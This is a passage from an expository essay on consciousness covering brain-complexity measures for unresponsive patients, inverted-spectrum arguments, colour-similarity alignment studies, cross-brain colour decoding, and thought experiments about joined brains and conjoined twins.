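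1. They hold a magnetic coil against the patient's head and deliver a brief pulse, which activates the patch of cortex beneath it. This is transcranial magnetic stimulation, or TMS. They repeat it many times.
2. An EEG cap with about 60 electrodes records the brain's response over the next 300 milliseconds or so.
3. A computer estimates where in the cortex the signals came from. It makes a table with a row for each place and a column for each moment, and enters 1 where the pulse caused significant activity and 0 elsewhere.
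4. It then compresses the table, much as a computer shrinks a file, by looking for repetition.
5. It adjusts the result for the size of the table and the proportion of 1s, which gives a score between 0 and roughly 1.
6. The researchers stimulate several places on the head and keep the highest score.

The compression step is easy to try by hand. Read a row of digits from the left, and end a piece as soon as it forms a sequence that has not occurred before. The row 0101010101010101 breaks into only three pieces, 0, 1 and all the rest, because everything after the second digit repeats what came earlier. The row 0110100011100101 has just as many 1s but breaks into seven pieces: 0, 1, 10, 100, 0111, 0010 and 1. If c is the number of pieces in the whole table and L the number of entries, the index is

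PCI = c · log₂L / (L · H),

where H is the entropy of the entries, which is 1 when half of them are 1s and close to 0 when nearly all are the same. A large table of random digits would score about 1.

The table compresses well if only the patch under the coil responds, because it is then mostly 0s, or if the whole cortex responds in the same way at once. The score is high only when many areas respond in different ways. *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG*, a 2026 review by an international expert group, describes simple local responses in vegetative patients and widespread, complex ones in minimally conscious patients.

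To interpret a score, researchers need to know which scores go with consciousness. In *Stratification of Unresponsive Patients by an Independently Validated Index of Brain Complexity*, Silvia Casarotto and colleagues (2016) studied 150 people who could report their experiences, including healthy volunteers and brain-injured patients able to communicate. They counted people as conscious if they were awake and responsive, or if they reported an experience after waking from dreaming sleep or ketamine anaesthesia. They counted people as unconscious if they had been unresponsive in sleep or under other anaesthetics and reported nothing on waking. A cut-off of 0.31 separated the two groups without error.

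*Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms* reports that people under ketamine are as unresponsive as people under xenon or propofol, but can still have experiences, as in dreaming sleep. The paper's index of brain complexity stays high under ketamine but falls under xenon and propofol. So the index tracks what people later say they experienced, even when their behaviour at the time is the same.

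The index seems closer than anything else in medicine to the consciousness-meter that Jimenez and colleagues say nobody has, but its scale is still based on people's reports. Casarotto's "unconscious" group consisted of people who reported nothing afterwards, so the index, like a detector trained on dream reports, may pick out what people remember instead of what they experienced.

In Casarotto's study, 36 of 38 minimally conscious patients (95 percent) scored above the cut-off. *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients* repeated the test in a new group, and 11 of 12 (92 percent) scored above it, though with so few patients the true rate could be as low as about 62 percent. Even so, the test does far better than command tests, which detected only 38 percent of responsive patients, so a low score is much stronger evidence against consciousness than a failed command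 test.

But 4 of the 11 vegetative patients in the later study also scored above the cut-off, as did 9 of 43 in Casarotto's. These patients may be aware, or the index may be wrong about them, and neither their behaviour nor another measurement of the same kind can show which. The study suggests that they might have a hidden capacity for consciousness, which is a weaker claim than that they are conscious, since a brain may be able to support experience without having any at the time of the test.

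Aubinet, Claassen and colleagues note in *Covert consciousness* that researchers have used the same label for patients whose brains give a highly complex response to a pulse and patients who change their brain activity on command. The evidence in the two cases differs considerably. A patient who follows a command has done something people do when they are aware, while a patient with a complex response has a brain like those of people who said they were aware. Inferring awareness from that resemblance is Hyslop's version of the argument from analogy, with the resemblance measured as a number.

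### What doctors do with the results

Guidelines remain cautious about brain tests. The American Academy of Neurology's *Practice Guideline Update Recommendations* (2018), reaffirmed in July 2024, allows them when bedside findings are ambiguous. European guidance from 2020 suggests considering them alongside other assessments. Both recommendations are weak. In 2025, a panel of 18 experts drew up a six-step plan for intensive care, from identifying these patients and treating anything that might mask their awareness, such as sedation, to talking with the family. Bodien, Busl and colleagues, who wrote up the plan, say advanced imaging and EEG are promising but still have limited clinical use. Only a few academic hospitals can do the tests. Gorenshtein and colleagues recommend reporting any positive EEG result with the false-alarm rate of the exact rule behind it, including the number of attempts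 the rule allows.

Doctors often make these judgements while deciding whether to continue life support. A false positive may prolong treatment and give a family false hope, while a false negative may contribute to ending the life of a patient who is aware. In the worked example, a doctor who read a negative result as "unaware" would be wrong 16 percent of the time.

Families also want to know whether the patient is suffering. Farah hoped that doctors could answer this by looking for pain in the brain. In 2012 Owen's team asked a patient directly. According to BBC reports at the time, Scott Routley, a Canadian whom doctors had considered vegetative for more than a decade after a car accident, indicated through his brain activity that he was not in pain.

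## Whether one person's experience can be compared with another's

Scott Routley could tell his doctors that he was not in pain. If he had said that he was, they would have learned that he was having an experience and roughly what type, but not what it was like for him. Two patients who both rate their pain at six out of ten may feel quite different things, and neither can feel the other's pain to check. So even if we grant that other people have experiences, we can still ask whether anyone can find out how those experiences compare. This is the question of character, which philosophers usually discuss in terms of colour because two people can easily look at the same colour at the same time.

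### Violets and marigolds

John Locke raised the question in 1689, in a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inverted Qualia*. He supposed that a violet might produce in one man's mind the experience that a marigold produces in another's, and vice versa. Each man would have learned the word "blue" from violets and "yellow" from marigolds, so they would agree on the flowers' colors and sort them equally well. Locke concluded that the difference "could never be known", because one man's mind cannot pass into another man's body to see how things appear there.

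This is the inverted spectrum, and its usual target today is functionalism. In the modern version, a ripe tomato gives a woman called Invert the experience that grass gives a woman called Nonvert, and her other colours are swapped to match. The argument then runs like this:

1. If functionalism is true, two people whose mental states have all the same causes and effects have the same experiences.
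2. Invert and Nonvert could have states with all the same causes and effects, and still experience tomatoes differently.
3. So functionalism is false.

Philosophers have used the same argument against physicalism by supposing that Invert and Nonvert are physical duplicates. That supposition is much harder to believe, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that anyone who does believe it could argue from zombies instead.

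Sydney Shoemaker and Ned Block defended the possibility of colour inversion with a story in stages. A man wakes one morning and complains that the sky looks yellow and lemons look blue. He learns to call the sky "blue" again, though he remembers that it used to look different. Then he loses that memory, and he talks and acts as he did before. If he can end up in this condition, somebody else could have been in it from birth. Daniel Dennett objected that if the man calls the sky blue without hesitation and notices nothing odd, perhaps it looks blue to him again, and his memory of a change may have been mistaken even before he lost it. Dennett's doubt is reasonable, and it makes comparing experiences harder, because after the memory loss even the man could not say whether his colours were still inverted.

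Inversion also supports an argument about knowledge, which matters more here than the one against functionalism. If what other people say and do fits inversion just as well as it fits their seeing tomatoes as I do, and I have no other evidence, then I don't know how tomatoes look to them. Locke thought that people's colour experiences were probably very similar, but did not say why. A few years earlier, Nicolas Malebranche thought that few people had exactly the same sensation of red, yellow or blue. Neither offered evidence, but psychologists have since found some.

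### The lopsided colour solid

PhilPapers' *The Inverted Spectrum* notes that the argument needs at least one of the senses to be symmetrical, so that swapping its experiences leaves all the relations between them unchanged. Human colour vision is a poor candidate. Colours differ in hue, lightness and saturation (vividness), and arranging them by all three produces a lopsided solid. For example, the most vivid yellows are lighter than the most vivid blues. If Invert's hues were rotated halfway round the colour circle, she would say that the most vivid blues were lighter than the most vivid yellows, and other people would notice.

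The vision scientist Stephen Palmer identified three swaps that avoid this problem. One exchanges red with green, another exchanges blue with yellow and black with white, and the third makes all three exchanges. Even these have difficulties, because people can distinguish more shades between red and blue than between green and yellow, so someone with red and green exchanged would tell apart a different number of shades. Exchanging blue with yellow is also a problem, because dark yellow looks brown, which people treat as a separate colour, while dark blue still looks blue.

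Shoemaker answered by considering people who see only in shades of grey, in whom an exchange of light and dark is easier to imagine. Block answered that there could be creatures with more symmetrical colour vision than ours. These answers may rescue the argument against functionalism, which needs only a possible case, but they do not make it more likely that a neighbour with ordinary human vision has inverted colours.

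Smaller differences in how people see colour do exist. In 1968 Leo Hurvich and colleagues asked 50 people to find the light that looked green without any hint of blue or yellow. Their choices ranged in wavelength from 490 to 520 nanometres. A light 15 nanometres away from a person's pure green looks distinctly bluish or yellowish to that person, so a light that looks pure green to one person looks tinged with another colour to someone else. Treating this as a discovery about how colours look to others, as most people would, assumes that "no hint of blue or yellow" describes the same experience in everybody. Some philosophers hold that comparing the quality of two people's experiences does not make sense.

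### Matching colours without their names

To test whether colour experiences are related to one another in the same way in two people, a researcher must not assume from the start that one person's red corresponds to the other's. Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2025) avoided this assumption in *Is my "red" your "red"?* with unsupervised alignment, which matches two sets of experiences using only the relations within each set.

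Three colours are enough to show how the method works. Ann rates how different each pair of colours a, b and c looks, putting a and b at a distance of 1, b and c at 2, and a and c at 3. Ben does the same with three colours, but the researcher has lost track of which is which and calls them x, y and z. Ben puts y and z at 1, x and z at 2, and x and y at 3. The researcher can pair Ann's colours with Ben's in six ways. For each way, she squares the difference between each of Ann's distances and the corresponding one of Ben's, then adds up the squares.

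| Ann's a, b, c paired with Ben's | Ben's distances, in the order 1, 2, 3 for Ann | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| y, z, x | 1, 2, 3 | 0 |
| z, y, x | 1, 3, 2 | 2 |
| x, z, y | 2, 1, 3 | 2 |
| z, x, y | 2, 3, 1 | 6 |
| x, y, z | 3, 1, 2 | 6 |
| y, x, z | 3, 2, 1 | 8 |

Only the first pairing fits perfectly, so the researcher has worked out which of Ben's colours corresponds to Ann's a without being told. If all three colours had been equally far apart for both of them, all six pairings would have fitted perfectly, and she could not have worked out which colours corresponded. If the distances had been 1, 2 and 2, two pairings would have fitted perfectly, differing only in a swap of two colours. Such a swap is a small inverted spectrum, which judgements of similarity could not detect.

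Kawakita and colleagues used 93 colours, which can be paired up in about 10¹⁴⁴ ways, far too many to try. Their method, Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport, finds a good pairing step by step. The computer begins with a loose pairing in which each colour in one set can be linked partly to several in the other. It then adjusts the links to reduce

mismatch = Σ (Dᵢⱼ − D′ₖₗ)² GᵢₖGⱼₗ

Here Dᵢⱼ is the distance between colours i and j in the first set, D′ₖₗ is the distance between k and l in the second, and Gᵢₖ is the strength of the link between i and k. The sum runs over every combination of i, j, k and l. When each colour has just one partner, as in the toy case, the result is proportional to the mismatch in the table. The computer can get stuck on a pairing that no small adjustment improves, so the researchers ran it 200 times with different settings and starting points and kept the pairing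 with the lowest mismatch. They checked whether red had been paired with red only after choosing that pairing.

### Two groups that match and two that do not

The online volunteers included 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 who said they were colour-blind, which the researchers checked with a version of the Ishihara test, in which people look for figures hidden in patterns of coloured dots. Most of the colour-blind group probably had trouble with red and green. The 93 colours form 4,371 pairs, counting each colour paired with itself, and no volunteer rated more than 162 of them. That is too few to map one person's colours, so Kawakita and colleagues pooled the ratings of 128 randomly chosen people and compared them with the pooled ratings of another 128. They did this 20 times for each comparison and averaged the results.

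| Groups compared | Right colour is the best match | Right colour in the top three | Right colour in the top five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical with typical | 51% | 83% | 94% |
| Colour-blind with colour-blind | 57% | 87% | 95% |
| Typical with colour-blind | 3.8% | 8.3% | 11.7% |
| Guessing | 1.1% | 3.2% | 5.4% |

When both groups had the same type of vision, the computer usually matched each colour with itself or one very like it, but it did little better than guessing between typical and colour-blind groups. A conventional comparison, which lines up red with red from the start, would have missed most of this difference. In one example, the distances between colours for a typical and a colour-blind group had a correlation of 0.66, which sounds like fair agreement. But in simulations, the researchers found that pairs of structures with a correlation of about 0.7 could align almost perfectly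 or not at all.

The alignment probably failed because reds and greens lie close together for the colour-blind groups and far apart for the others. This is good evidence of a difference in experience. If one person finds red and green very different and another finds them nearly the same, and both are judging how the colours look, then at least one of the two colours must look different to the second person than to the first. The test does not show which one. It also does not show that blue looks different to colour-blind people than to others, because a difference in one part of the structure can disrupt how colours are paired in another.

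The successful alignments are harder to interpret, partly because they are between groups. Pooling people's ratings can hide a few people whose colours are arranged unusually. The mathematics would be the same for two individuals, but Kawakita and colleagues estimate that each person would have to make more than 4,000 ratings. Masafumi Oizumi, who led the work with Naotsugu Tsuchiya, says in the University of Tokyo's *Is my red your red?* (2025) that the team could not say anything about individual differences.

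Some evidence suggests that individuals differ. Zimnicki and Rogers (2025), in *Triadic comparisons reveal representational motifs in human color perception*, asked people to compare 58 colours, three at a time, and built a separate map from each person's answers. A person's own map predicted their answers to new questions better than other people's maps or a standard map of colour space did. The maps fell into two clusters, one with more sharply separated colour categories and the other more continuous. Age seems to matter less. Kyoto University's *Do you see what I see?* (2025) describes a study of young children whose similarity judgements had nearly the same structure as adults'.

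### Is there more to red than its place among the colours?

If researchers mapped two people completely and the maps matched, whether they would know that red looks the same to both would depend on what experiences are. On the structural view, an experience is determined by its relations to other experiences. Seeing red is the experience that is closer to seeing pink than to seeing green, warmer than seeing blue, and so on through every comparison a person could make. In the strong form of this view, these relations are all there is to the quality of red, so two people whose structures matched completely would experience the same red. In *Towards a structural turn in consciousness science*, Kleiner sees a turn towards structure across almost all the fields that study consciousness.

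The obvious reply is that two people's experiences could have all the same relations to one another and still differ in quality, as Invert's and Nonvert's would if colour space were symmetrical. The philosopher Keith Allen makes a similar reply to the colour study in *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*. He objects to the hypothesis that experiences with the same overall structure are identical, and points out that large language models also produce colour similarities like those of people with typical vision.

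Kawakita and colleagues agree with him more than the news coverage of their work suggests. They treat matching structure as one necessary condition for having the same experience, and use language models to show that it isn't sufficient. In a separate study with the same method, *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, the colour similarities that GPT-4 gave aligned with those of people with typical vision but not with those of colour-blind people, where one colour in 93 matched. The researchers do not conclude that GPT-4 experiences red.

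The GPT-4 example counts against using structure to establish that an experience is present, but less clearly against using it to compare what experiences are like. GPT-4 learned from what people with colour vision had written, so its answers could reflect the similarities they see between colours whether or not it experiences anything. A defender of the structural view can say that structure settles what an experience is like once something else has settled that there is one.

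How well structure can be used to compare two people's experiences depends on how symmetrical experience is. Suppose a woman sees only in shades of grey, and a man sees the same shades with light and dark exchanged. If the shades are evenly spaced, the distances between them are the same for both people, so a strict structuralist has to say that white looks the same to both. Most people find that hard to believe, since black and white look so different to anyone who sees both. The structuralist can answer that the woman's experiences also have other relations. Glare hurts, for example, and she might find white more like a loud noise than a soft one. Kawakita and colleagues propose comparing experiences across the senses for this reason, because each added relation leaves fewer ways to match two people. The philosophers David Hilbert and Mark Kalderon argued that every possible set of qualities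 must be asymmetrical, which would mean that a swap could always be detected in principle.

Palmer argued that behaviour can reveal the relations between a person's experiences but nothing beyond those relations. Bernard Harrison (1999), in *Logical possibility and the isomorphism constraint*, replied that the sceptic's case doesn't make sense, because nobody can coherently specify two sets of experiences that differ in quality but have all the same relations. It is hard to say what the difference would be without naming a relation that one set has and the other lacks. But a man who woke to a yellow sky could say that it now looked the way lemons had looked the day before. Harrison would have to show that such a comparison makes sense within one person's life but not between two people.

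An older problem limits the strong form of structuralism about experience. In 1928 the mathematician Max Newman objected to Bertrand Russell's theory that physics tells us only about structure. Any three things can be given distances of 1, 2 and 3 if one is free to choose what counts as distance. To say something substantial, a structuralist therefore has to specify which relations matter. The natural choice is how alike two experiences feel, which makes the view informative but brings a felt quality back into the account of what quality is.

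The colour studies still narrow the possibilities. If human colour space is as lopsided as it seems, most ways of swapping one person's colours would show up in their judgements. The remaining possibility is that someone's whole range of colours is replaced by qualities that nobody else has, arranged in exactly the same pattern. Mill's reasoning about other minds applies to this possibility, which adds a second set of qualities to explain judgements that the first set already explains.

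### Colours read from other people's brains

Similarities between brains give a separate reason to expect similar experiences, if like causes have like effects, as Alec Hyslop argued. The neuroscientists Michael Bannert and Andreas Bartels tested how similar people's brain responses to colour are. Earlier decoders could identify the colour someone was seeing only after training on that person's own responses. Bannert and Bartels identified it using other people's responses, according to the University of Tübingen's *Signals from the brain reveal what color a person is seeing* (2025).

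Researchers scanned 15 adults with fMRI in two types of session. In the first, the volunteers watched a black-and-white checkerboard pattern move across the visual field, so that the researchers could map which part of each person's visual cortex responds to which part of the scene. In the second, they watched expanding rings in red, green or yellow, each at two levels of brightness. Dolan (2025), in *Neuroscientists can now predict what color you're seeing*, explains that the researchers used only the black-and-white scans to match activity in one brain to activity in another. They then trained a decoder on the colour scans of all but one volunteer and used it to predict the colours that the remaining volunteer was seeing. It did so significantly better than chance, and it could also distinguish bright rings from dim ones.

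The decoder succeeded because parts of the visual cortex favour different colours depending on where in the visual field they respond, and these preferences are similar from person to person. Technology Networks' *Do We All See Red the Same Way?* describes one area where parts responding near the centre of gaze favoured yellow and parts responding further out favoured red. Each visual area had its own pattern, and the researchers could often predict from the other participants' brains which colour a small cube of one person's cortex would favour.

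This counts against the idea that each brain has a private code for colour. If one volunteer's brain had responded to red as the others responded to green, the decoder would have consistently misclassified her red rings as green. The result is weaker evidence about how colours look, because the decoder may be using side effects of an uneven layout that has little to do with what makes red look red. Bannert told Dolan that the relation between brain activity and experience might still "differ wildly across people". In the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics' *The colors we perceive follow consistent brain codes in all humans* (2025), he doubts that current methods could establish whether two people's experiences of a colour are identical. Bartels likewise told Sanders, in *Your red is my red, at least to our brains*, that the findings cannot show how it feels to see red.

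The study also used only three colours, none of them blue, and every volunteer had normal colour vision, so it shows nothing about how colour-blind people's brains would compare. It didn't include the people who would make the best test of inversion either. Red-green colour blindness can arise when the cells in the eye that should contain the red-sensitive pigment contain the green-sensitive one, or the other way round. The philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin pointed out in 1996 that genetics predicts a few men with both faults, whose two pigments are swapped. Their colour vision would be nearly normal. If the brain tells red from green by which cells are active, tomatoes might look to these men as grass looks to everybody else. Researchers have not yet confirmed such a case, but if they did, they could check whether the man's brain responded to red as other brains respond to green.

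### Joining two brains

In all these studies, each volunteer has only their own experiences, and researchers compare the volunteers' reports or brains. A few people are colour-blind in only one eye, so they can compare two ways of seeing directly. Some have said that they see mostly yellows and blues with the colour-blind eye.

Several thinkers have proposed joining two brains to give one person direct access to another's experiences. The philosopher Colin McGinn has suggested something similar, according to the science writer John Horgan. In 1997 the neurologist V. S. Ramachandran and the philosopher William Hirstein imagined a cable of nerve fibres carrying signals from the colour area of one person's brain to that of someone who cannot see colour. They argued that experience seems private mainly because people have to translate it into words, which the cable would make unnecessary.

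Hirstein argued in *Mindmelding* (2012) that one person could directly experience another's conscious states. He thinks that the brain separates its conscious representations, such as a patch of red, from the executive processes that attend to them and use them to guide action. The representations are mostly towards the back of the brain, and the executive processes depend on the frontal lobes. For Ann to share Ben's experience of red, surgeons would connect her executive processes to the representation in his brain, rather than copy it into hers. She could then use it as she normally uses her own. If Hirstein is right, experiences are private only because no one has yet made this kind of connection between brains.

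### Krista and Tatiana Hogan

Krista and Tatiana Hogan, born in British Columbia in 2006, are conjoined at the head, and a bridge of tissue connects one girl's thalamus to the other's. Most signals from the senses pass through the thalamus on their way to the cortex, so this connection might carry sensory signals from one twin to the other's brain.

Most of what people know about the conjoined twins Krista and Tatiana comes from their family, their doctors and journalists. In *Could Conjoined Twins Share a Mind?* (2011), written for *The New York Times Magazine*, Susan Dominus described a test from when the twins were toddlers. Doctors covered Krista's eyes, flashed a light at Tatiana's, and recorded an electrical response over Krista's visual cortex. Dominus also watched Krista gulp a drink while Tatiana, who was looking elsewhere, put a hand to her own chest and said "Whoa!" Krista liked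 ketchup and Tatiana did not, and the family reported that Tatiana would try to scrape it off her own tongue when only Krista was eating it.

The flashing light is the most reliable of these observations, but it shows only that signals from one girl's eyes reached the other's visual cortex, which can also happen without experience. The other reports bear more directly on what the girls felt, but they are much less controlled. Tatiana could hear her sister slurping and may have reacted to the sound, and a family that believes the girls share sensations will notice the times when they seem to.

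Even if the reports are accurate, they allow two interpretations. The girls may share a single experience of ketchup, or signals from Krista's tongue may reach both cortices and give each girl her own experience of the taste. Their disagreement about ketchup slightly favours the second interpretation, since a single experience, including its pleasantness, should have pleased both or neither. But they may share the taste and differ in how they react to it. The philosopher Tom Cochrane, in *A case of shared consciousness* (2021), accepts that practical experiments cannot directly show whether the twins share experiences, but argues that they probably do, because the brain processes the content of an experience locally and both girls have access to the same processing.

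### What a joined brain would show

The main objection to treating brain joining as observation is that the observer would only have a new experience of her own, and would learn nothing about the other person once surgeons had separated them. A. J. Ayer had made much the same point about telepathy.

The first half of the objection looks right for Ramachandran and Hirstein's cable. Some blind people can see flashes and rough shapes with implants that pass signals from a camera to the nerves of the eye, but nobody concludes that the camera sees. Similarly, if signals from Ben's brain make Ann's colour area produce red, she has learned that his signals can cause an experience in her, but a machine that sent her the same signals would cause the same experience.

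In Hirstein's version the representation stays in Ben's brain, so the comparison with the camera is less exact. Whether Ann would share an experience Ben was already having depends on which theory of consciousness is true. Victor Lamme, who thinks that activity in the visual areas is enough, could say that Ben's red was conscious before Ann connected to it. Cohen and Dennett could say that connecting Ann's executive processes made the information available, and so made it conscious, as they said of the equipment attached to the isolated colour areas. The neuroscientist Christof Koch has argued that, on integrated information theory, two brains with enough connections between them would fuse into a single mind; Ann would then no longer be a separate observer of Ben.

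If physical events have only physical causes, Ann's testimony would not show which theory is right, because Kleiner and Hartmann's theorem applies to two joined brains as well as to one.

The second half of the objection, that joining shows nothing about Ben once he is separate, is too strong. A thermometer slightly changes the temperature of the water it measures, but people still use it to learn how warm the water was. If Ben noticed no change when the surgeons made or removed the connection, and his colour area behaved the same throughout, it would be strange to think that red had looked different to him for those few hours. The surgeons could also start with a few fibres and add more, to check whether the connection itself changed anything. That would be good evidence about what Ben's experience is like, for someone who already grants that he has experiences.

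What Ann sees through fibres connecting her brain to Ben's would be good evidence about his experience only if the fibres went to the right places. Suppose that a tomato looks red to Ann through her own eyes and green through the connection. Ben's colours may be inverted relative to hers, or the surgeons may have crossed the fibres. To rule out a crossing, the surgeons would have to know which of his cells correspond to which of hers. They could connect the cells that respond to tomatoes in both brains, but that would assume that the same stimulus produces the same experience in both people. Or they could look for the wiring that preserves the relations between all the colours. Kawakita and colleagues solved the same matching problem for similarity judgements, but in both cases, wherever the relations are symmetrical, more than one matching preserves them.

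Part of Ayer's argument therefore survives. He was right that any toothache Ann felt would be hers, but it might also be Ben's if they shared a single brain state. She would still have to infer that it was his, but she could do so by tracing nerve fibres instead of watching him hold his jaw.

The Hogan twins could make a comparison that Locke thought impossible. If Tatiana tasted ketchup on her own tongue and then, blindfolded and without other cues, through Krista's, she could say whether the two tastes were alike. No one else could make that comparison, but both tastes would be Tatiana's, so she would not be comparing her experience with Krista's.
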